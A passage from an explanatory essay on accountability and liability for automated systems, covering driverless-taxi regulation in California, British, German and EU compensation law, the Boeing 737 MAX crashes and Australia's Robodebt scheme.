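A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the need for rules on how driverless taxi companies respond to emergencies. With traffic signals out, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

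The rules on remote staff are looser. Remote assistants and remote drivers need training and a valid licence, but the DMV accepts foreign licences. The rules limit remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving in a shift but set no such limit for remote taxi drivers.

### When a driverless car breaks traffic law

A police officer who stops a driverless car has nobody to give a ticket to. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. (The legislature's committee gives an earlier start date, but the DMV announced the July one, as the Miami Herald reported.)

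The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The notice goes where the car's registration documents are kept. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. Under California *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice.

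A human driver who runs a red light faces a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The notice, by contrast, carries no set penalty, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers liable for their cars' violations. In *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), the Judicial Council of California, the state courts' governing body, opposed that version. Britain's Act goes further than the final version by letting the government fine the company for a traffic infraction.

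The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, saw the notices mainly as data. With enough notices, the DMV could identify a pattern and adjust a company's permit, according to the Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024). This makes sense for a fleet running the same software, because a hundred cars making the same illegal turn have one cause. A permit restriction would also matter more to Waymo than a trivial $200 fine for each turn.

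But the DMV gets the data through the company. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the committee could not see how an officer would check that the notice had arrived. A company can lose its permit for failing to pass on a notice (California DMV, 2026), but only if someone discovers that it is missing. After Cruise, it is odd that the state did not ask the police to send a copy to the DMV as well as to the company.

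### Waymo and the freeway ban

In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict operations. On 5 November, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

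Waymo had already paused freeway rides and filed a federal recall after its cars entered construction zones in May. The recall described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, and the incidents recurred (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A recall obliges a company to offer a remedy, but Waymo's evidently wasn't enough.

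Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also suspended freeway rides in other states, where California's order does not apply, but continued testing there with people at the wheel. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

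This is probably the best evidence that the new system can work. The DMV acted within a week, before anyone was injured, and without restricting Waymo's service on ordinary streets. It judged the behaviour of the whole fleet instead of looking for one person's mistake. But road crews, police and other drivers could see these incidents, and a fault that showed up only in Waymo's logs would have been much harder to catch.

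### Tesla's two kinds of automation

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system for private owners requires constant human supervision, so the owner can bear most of the blame for a crash, as the driver did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In June 2025, Tesla also began running what it calls a fully autonomous taxi service in Austin, Texas. Its passengers have no duty to watch the road, so Tesla cannot blame a crash on an inattentive customer.

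Tesla has a stronger reason to be open about who or what is controlling its taxis because its remote staff can drive them. For the same reason, Markey's office was especially concerned that Tesla would not say how often these staff help. Tesla told the senator that it logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions each week. A regulator could use those logs to find out how often staff help, but would have to request them.

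### Proposals in Washington

No federal standard governed remote assistance when Markey published his findings in March 2026, and he asked NHTSA to act. NHTSA has some influence through the conditions it attaches to exemptions from its vehicle standards. Its exemption allowing Zoox to demonstrate its robotaxis includes training and reporting requirements for remote staff, but these apply only to Zoox.

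In July, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This would be a considerable change, because federal standards have mostly covered a vehicle's construction and equipment and left its driving to the states. The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to standardise what companies do when their vehicles encounter fires, crashes and other emergencies (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). Waymo also wants a national framework. A single set of rules could give every state the protections California has or, if it overrides state law, stop California from going further.

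### Who can hold the companies to account

Waymo's main defence is its safety record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If robotaxis prevent that many injuries, restricting them would leave more people injured, and a regulator that responds only to alarming videos could do more harm than good. This resembles Huq's argument that a procedure should be judged by all its errors. But a good average doesn't excuse a known fault that endangers a particular group, such as road workers.

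City officials complain about driverless cars that block traffic. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about blockages that lasted minutes or even hours. These stops rarely appear in crash statistics, but they can delay a bus or an ambulance. By July 2026, after further traffic jams on Independence Day, the city was taking its concerns to Washington (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). In Bovens's terms, a city can question the company but has little power to impose consequences. It has the right to order cars out of an emergency area, but not much say over where and how they operate the rest of the time.

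Permits, reports and recalls provide a form of systemic accountability, particularly in California. Companies must explain their conduct to regulators who can shut down all or part of their service. The main weakness is that regulators get much of their information from the companies. Giving regulators independent access to remote assistance logs and sending them police notices directly would reduce that dependence without requiring a person behind the wheel.

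Individual responsibility within the company is also less clear in the United States than under Britain's Act, which can make a nominated individual criminally liable for false safety information. American authorities penalized the company for the Cruise crash, and no manager had signed a public statement accepting responsibility for how the car would behave after a collision.

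## Compensation without proof that a person was at fault

Someone injured by a car has traditionally had to sue for negligence to get compensation, since fines and permit restrictions don't provide it. They must identify a person who owed them a duty of care and prove that this person's carelessness caused the injury. This is often simple with a human driver, because a witness may have seen the driver using a phone, for example, and the driver's insurer pays.

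Suppose instead that a carmaker sends out an overnight update meant to stop its Level 3 cars braking for shadows. The next day, one of them is driving itself at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. With the old software, the car would have braked at once and, on a dry road, stopped about 3 metres short of her. The new software takes half a second longer to confirm the detection before braking, and the car hits her at about 29 kilometres an hour.

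She would struggle to identify anyone who was careless. The owner only accepted an update, and the person in the driving seat was allowed to look away. An engineer may have chosen the new threshold too hastily, but she doesn't know which engineer, and the code may have come from a supplier. Reducing false alarms is a legitimate aim, so she would have to show that a competent team would have tested the update more thoroughly or set the threshold differently. To prove causation, she needs to know what the old version would have done, which means obtaining the car's recordings and both versions of the software, then paying an expert to compare them. This could easily cost more than the damages for a broken leg.

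Ordinary motor insurance doesn't ensure compensation when no driver was at fault. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that such insurance traditionally covers damage caused by the driver's fault, whereas an accident involving an automated vehicle is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Under Part 1 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to show that the vehicle was driving itself, that it at least partly caused the accident, and that the accident caused the damage claimed. They don't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

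A vehicle is driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The Act therefore does nothing for someone hit by the nurse's Level 2 car, who would still have to prove that she drove negligently. (Given the messages, that shouldn't be hard.)

The person in the driving seat can claim for their own injuries too, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate. Compensation for injuries has no limit, but compensation for property damage is currently limited to £1.2 million and doesn't cover the car.

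If the pedestrian was careless, the court reduces her compensation. Judges normally do this by comparing her fault with the defendant's, but software can't be at fault, so under the Act they treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. It isn't obvious how to weigh a pedestrian's mistake against the fictional fault of a company that wasn't involved in the accident.

The Act also gives owners a reason to install updates. If an accident happens because the owner did not install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, the policy can exclude cover for the owner's injuries. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

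Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to her. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that this claim rests on existing common law and product liability law, so the insurer must prove negligence or a defect, as the victim would have had to. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product. This makes the insurer's claim harder if a later update introduced the defect. But an insurer can afford experts and may have several claims about the same model.

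British ministers have yet to authorise any car as self-driving, so courts have had little chance to interpret any of this.

### Germany makes the keeper pay

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle must compensate anyone injured by its operation, even if nobody was careless and the vehicle had no defect. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside the vehicle, which does not cover an error in the vehicle's own software. Keepers must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

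Germany has had a version of this rule since 1909. It applies to every car, so someone hit by a car with driver assistance doesn't have to prove whether a human or a computer was steering. That is a considerable advantage over the British Act, under which the victim's claim can depend on which feature was switched on.

In return, the law caps what the keeper owes. For an ordinary vehicle, the limit is €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. In 2017 legislators doubled these limits to €10 million and €2 million for damage caused by the use of an automated driving function. If the claims exceed the cap, each victim gets a proportionately smaller payment. One pedestrian's claim will rarely reach €10 million, but the claims could exceed that if an automated lorry hits a coach. The caps don't apply to claims based on fault, so victims of such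 an accident would have to prove that someone was at fault to recover the rest.

The driver is also liable unless they prove that they weren't at fault. Drivers who were using an automated function as the law permits should usually be able to prove this. But an injured driver can't claim under the keeper's strict liability, because it excludes people who were operating the vehicle.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

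The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Both make a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text excluded that day, but a later correction included it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

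The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product and extends liability beyond the sale. Manufacturers are responsible for defects that arise while the product is still under their control, for instance because they failed to provide a security update (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A carmaker that sends out a bad update can't avoid liability by proving that the car was fine when it left the factory.

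A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form people can understand, which matters because an injured pedestrian could do little with long sensor logs.

Courts must also presume certain things in the victim's favour, unless the manufacturer disproves them:

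- The product was defective if the manufacturer withheld evidence the court had ordered it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the victim shows that the point in question is likely.

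The victim can recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if a driver's carelessness contributed to the accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages because of how the jury divided the fault.

The rules are unclear for cars already on the road. A car sold in 2024 stays under the old rules, but a 2027 update might count as a new product, or as a modification substantial enough to make the car itself a new product. Manufacturers and victims will presumably dispute this for years.

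### How far member states have got

Each country has to turn a directive into national law, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only initial steps, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

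The delay affects victims because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, someone suing a carmaker may have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording permits.

National laws will also differ. Most of the states Freeman and colleagues examined are keeping the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but Finland's draft omits it. Reed Smith says that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions that depend on complexity, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

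### The late-braking car under each law

Suppose the car and its update are new enough for the directive to apply, and the British Act covers the car if the accident happens in Britain.

| Law | Who pays the pedestrian | What she must prove besides her injuries | Who might learn why the car braked late |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 2018 Act | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | The insurer, if it pursues the manufacturer |
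| German keeper liability | The keeper or the keeper's insurer | The car's operation injured her | The insurer, if it pursues the manufacturer |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | The car or its software was defective and this caused her injuries, with help from the presumptions | Both sides and the court, unless they settle first |

The directive is the hardest of the three for her to use. The car did brake, so a judge may not see an obvious malfunction. She could show that the previous version would have stopped in time, but under the directive a product isn't defective just because a better version exists. She would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a car to stop for a pedestrian it could have avoided, or ask the court to presume a defect because the software is so complex. If the manufacturer's tests had shown late braking, she would probably win if they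 were disclosed.

In Germany, it would be sensible for the victim to claim from the keeper's insurer and leave others to investigate the software. The insurer can then take over her claim against the manufacturer, and the directive lets it use the same disclosure rules and presumptions that she could have used. The victim therefore gets paid fairly quickly, and a company with money and expertise looks into the cause. A British insurer can't rely on such presumptions, although English courts already order disclosure in ordinary lawsuits.

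### The AI Liability Directive and harm without injury

None of these laws would help the hotel worker who was refused a car loan because her income stops every winter. The Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. She might have a claim under data protection law, but only if someone broke that law.

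The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. If the victim proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to show that the output or failure caused the harm.

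The proposal covered organisations that use AI as well as those that make it, so it could have helped people harmed by a bank or an employer. But it still required a breach, so the hotel worker might have lost if the bank had followed every rule and the model simply handled seasonal income badly. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Many of these claims therefore still fall under national negligence law, where they are difficult to prove.

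### Paying without explaining

The main objection to paying victims this way is that once the insurer has paid the pedestrian, the carmaker may never have to explain why its update made the car slower to brake. A manufacturer facing an embarrassing disclosure order also has a good reason to settle. Helen Nissenbaum's warning about confusing liability with accountability reflects the same concern.

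Insured costs may do little to change the design either. Suppose the late braking causes 40 collisions a year among 200,000 cars, and each claim costs £50,000. The total is £2 million, which adds only £10 a year to the average premium. Owners would barely notice, and the manufacturer would pay nothing unless somebody pursued it for the money.

Recovery claims are the best reply to this. It wouldn't make sense for an insurer to spend £150,000 on experts to recover one payment of £50,000. But an insurer that covers a quarter of those cars would have ten such claims, worth £500,000, and could use the same analysis in all of them. It would probably also notice that the collisions began after the update, which no single pedestrian could see. The Law Commissions wanted companies to keep collision data for 39 months and share it with insurers, partly because insurers can't do this work without it.

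Premiums can also put pressure on manufacturers if insurers charge more for a model with a poor record and buyers care about the difference. An extra ten pounds a year won't persuade many people to choose another car. The effect would be stronger for a taxi company that buys thousands of vehicles, or for a manufacturer that insures its own cars and so pays the claims itself. Few self-driving cars are subject to these laws yet, so there is little evidence of how manufacturers will respond.

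Disclosure does more for accountability than either, since it can force a manufacturer to give an account to a court. The directive also requires final judgments from appeal courts and courts of last instance to be published, so that other victims can learn from them. But most injury claims settle before a final judgment, so someone outside the claim still has to investigate serious crashes, as Britain's no-blame inspectors are meant to do.

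### Ito's proposal to make public authorities liable

Keiichi Ito would move liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise automated driving, and have manufacturers pay into a compensation scheme modelled on the one for nuclear damage. The abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), starts from the German doctrine of permitted risk, under which society tolerates some dangerous activities because they are useful. Ito objects that everyone benefits from motor traffic, but the law has placed almost all of the burden of accidents on individual drivers. Ito considers this untenable once a driver's judgment plays no part in causing the accident.

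This has some appeal because an authority that approved the late-braking software helped decide how much danger pedestrians would face, yet it pays nothing under the other schemes. The victim would also know where to claim. However, nuclear law usually makes the plant's operator liable, so Ito borrows more from how it funds compensation than from how it assigns liability.

The authority would be investigating a crash for which it was liable, and might be reluctant to find that its approval was a mistake. The manufacturers' incentives would depend on how the scheme set their contributions. If every company paid the same amount per car, the company with the bad update would pass most of its costs on to its competitors. Contributions based on each company's crash record would avoid this, but someone would then have to establish which crashes the software had caused.

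## Whether systemic accountability leaves anyone answerable

Compensation doesn't always satisfy the people who receive it. In 2017 the Australian government took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, under Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In March 2026 an anti-corruption inquiry decided not to refer any officials to prosecutors. De Somerville told Wilson and Brown that nobody should be surprised "that no one's going to get in trouble" (*'Grossly disappointing'*).

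Her complaint is a serious objection to systemic accountability. If an inquiry concludes that dozens of people and several institutions contributed to a harm, each can blame the others and use "the system failed" as an excuse.

### When every member of a group has an excuse

The problem of many hands is partly about evidence, because investigators often can't establish who did what. Philosophers also discuss a harder version, in which everyone knows what each person did but nobody seems to be to blame. Philip Pettit developed it in a 2007 article on the responsibility of groups. Suppose three officials hold separate votes on whether a planned debt recovery system is lawful, accurate and affordable, and launch it if it passes all three.

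| | Lawful? | Accurate? | Affordable? | Should it launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second official | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third official | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

Three officials can each think that launching a system is a mistake, yet the system can still pass every vote by two to one if they vote on each requirement separately. If it then harms people, each official can truthfully say that they voted honestly and would have stopped the launch. Pettit would hold the group itself responsible, as well as any members who were at fault, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that nobody ever had to answer for the harm they caused.

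Holding a committee responsible as a group works for fines and compensation, but a court cannot imprison a committee. An investigator could also ask who chose a voting rule that let through a plan every member opposed.

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers settle this question. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that harms involving AI usually have many interconnected causes, from which the legal system must select specific people's contributions. Two of the best-documented failures of automation outside road transport show how that selection can turn out.

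### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could correct this with a switch, but five seconds later the software could push the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

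A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing and some American politicians initially pointed to the pilots' actions. Boeing stressed that an existing procedure, switching off the motor that moved the tail, would have stopped the software from moving it. Another Lion Air crew had used the procedure the day before the first crash, with the same fault on the same plane, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying, so they switched the motor back on.

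In September 2020 the Democratic majority on a US House committee published a much broader explanation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about this. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who had to protect the public's interests while working for the company they were checking.

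The pilots were already in the loop, so adding a human would not have prevented the crashes. One crew did save its plane, so human intervention could work, but Boeing had made safety depend on pilots diagnosing a fault in software they hadn't heard of. Software that compared the two sensors, as Boeing's redesigned version does, would have protected all the crews.

### Who answered for the 737 MAX

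In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case in return. According to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

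Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the plane, was the only person to face criminal charges. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about important changes to the software. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, later paid $1 million to settle the securities regulator's claim that he had misled investors. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

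The case against the company lasted four years longer, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department instead offered a new agreement to drop the charge in return for Boeing paying $1.1 billion and improving its compliance. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

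O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor did so reluctantly, after finding that the agreement was not consistent with the public interest. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to intervene in March 2026, holding that victims' families had a right to be consulted but not to appeal whether the dismissal was right. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

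Boeing has therefore admitted the conduct but has no conviction for it. Families can still win damages. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the Ethiopian Airlines families, so these trials are mainly about how much it owes, not who decided what.

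The systemic inquiry did not cause this outcome, though the outcome seems to support the objection. Prosecutors had built their case on deceit by two individuals, a much narrower account than the committee's. The decision to rely on one sensor and the pressure to avoid costly pilot training, which were central to the committee's explanation, were not obviously crimes.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt had no equivalent of the pilots. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, the software inferred an overpayment.

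A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly declare no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their average income over the year would be A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of those 13 fortnights. The person would receive a demand for A$2,275, possibly with a 10% penalty, despite owing nothing.

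The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 explained how this differed from earlier practice, in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Officials had compared tax and welfare data for years, but a mismatch only prompted a compliance officer to look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, more than 14 times as many per year, and the projected savings depended on involving staff as little as possible.

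The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to disprove a debt instead of the department having to establish one. Sometimes they needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most of the others.

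### What the Royal Commission explained

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. When the proposal reached cabinet in March, it no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that it was not.

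A systemic inquiry can evidently identify individuals as well as institutions. The Royal Commission's 2023 findings covered ministers' demand for savings, the rush to launch, the lack of consultation and the weakness of four watchdogs. They also covered individual conduct, including what the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, she referred people for further investigation.

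Staff who follow an unlawful rule produce unlawful debts, though more slowly than an automated system does. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the report's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". He is only partly right, because although an officer who had to confirm earnings with the employer before raising a debt would have prevented many false demands, the 2015 trials included a manual version in which staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax data when people didn't reply.

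The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also wanted managers to consult front-line staff when designing new programmes and respond to their feedback. Under these proposals, an officer who noticed that averaging didn't work would have a way to get the rule changed as well as correct individual debts.

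### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption body decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different official took over the investigation.

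The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services about averaging while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

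The reasoning about Morrison resembles the philosophical problem, except that it involves trust instead of voting. The Robodebt plan was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and the cabinet committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time. Ministers relied on department heads, who certified that each proposal was in order. Wilson had relied on assurances from Withnell's side that the scheme wouldn't use averaging. The investigation found that staff there were profoundly ignorant of social security law and under unreasonable pressure to deliver. Most people in this chain had some reason to trust the person before them, but someone had lied, and the investigation identified who.

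Corruption was also a much narrower question than whether people had done their jobs badly. The investigation agreed that there had been serious maladministration, but held that this is not necessarily corrupt. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. That is sensible advice about interpreting evidence, but a massive failure may deserve consequences even if nobody conspired.

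According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which found in 2024 that 12 had breached the service's code of conduct. The commission could fine, reprimand or demote only those who still worked in the public service. In March 2026 the Attorney-General told parliament that all the investigations were over (Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026)).

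Taxpayers bore most of the financial cost. The scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, and the government refunded or cancelled the debts. It paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Those who chose an individual assessment may wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme was supposed to save money, but The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

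### Ways to keep someone answerable

One remedy is to give named senior people a legal duty before anything goes wrong. British banks have had to do this since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in their area, a regulator can penalise them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that they knew about the problem.

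One example is a computer failure at the bank TSB. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. The supplier's assurance that it was ready did not excuse him.

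Under a duty like this, the question for Morrison might have been whether he should have checked the proposal, rather than whether he suspected it was misleading. He had been told a month earlier that it needed legislation, though he might still have had a good answer. The duty should attach to people who control the budget or the launch, to avoid creating another powerless safety manager. It should also still apply after they leave. The Royal Commission wanted the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former public servants and agency heads, who can otherwise escape discipline by retiring.

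Another remedy is joint liability, as in the 2006 British statute on asbestos claims, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. If a vendor is 80% at fault for a £100,000 loss but has gone bankrupt, the victim can still collect the full amount from the bank that used its software. The bank would therefore have a strong reason to check the vendor beforehand. Joint liability can be harsh on someone who contributed little, and it gets the victim paid without punishing anyone.

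A duty of candour makes concealment a wrong in itself. The Royal Commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to ensure that their staff use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman. The government told the anti-corruption investigators in February 2026 that it had implemented this recommendation. An honest answer in 2017 might have ended Robodebt more than two years sooner. It is also easier to prove that an official withheld a document than that the official caused a suicide. But the duty has the same limit as the penalties against Cruise, because someone who openly defends a terrible design has not broken it.

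Corporate offences address cases in which an organisation is at fault but no individual is. Under American federal law, prosecutors usually have to show that an employee committed a crime for the company's benefit, so the case against Boeing depended on what two pilots had told the FAA. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law of 2007, an organisation is guilty if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Prosecutors don't have to convict a manager first. Such an offence would have suited the evidence about MCAS better than a fraud charge did. But shareholders ultimately bear the fine, and most of them had nothing to do with the design.

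### Learning and punishment

To encourage people to speak openly, air accident investigators do not assign blame, and neither will Britain's planned inspectors for automated vehicles. International aviation rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation. Many reporting schemes also protect people who admit honest errors, but not those who were grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

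This protection can make later punishment impossible. In the Robodebt case, anti-corruption investigators could compel witnesses to answer, but the law kept key admissions out of any criminal trial. The public learned what Withnell and Wilson had done partly because of this protection. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the evidence without those admissions wasn't enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

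Victims can reasonably feel that this knowledge came from harm done to them. ACOSS (2026), an Australian welfare organisation, said that the findings would be devastating for them. Victims were also unable to follow much of the process. The Royal Commission had livestreamed its hearings, but the anti-corruption investigators heard witnesses in private for 35 days. The government kept the sealed chapter secret for more than two and a half years to avoid prejudicing any trial.

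The usual compromise is to run separate safety and criminal investigations. Safety investigators can share physical evidence and computer logs with the police while protecting witness statements. Prosecutors then have to build their own case, ideally before memories fade and documents disappear. This is expensive, and a safety inquiry that publishes first may still help defence lawyers prepare. Separate investigations also work better for a crash than for Robodebt, where much of the important evidence concerned what officials knew and intended.

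Besides punishment, many victims want to know what happened and to hear someone admit it. The judge who approved the 2026 settlement thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. An inquiry can offer that kind of public reckoning without a conviction. But it can't force anyone to feel responsible, and for people who think a crime went unpunished, it is a poor substitute for a conviction.

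### Responsibility across a chain of AI agents

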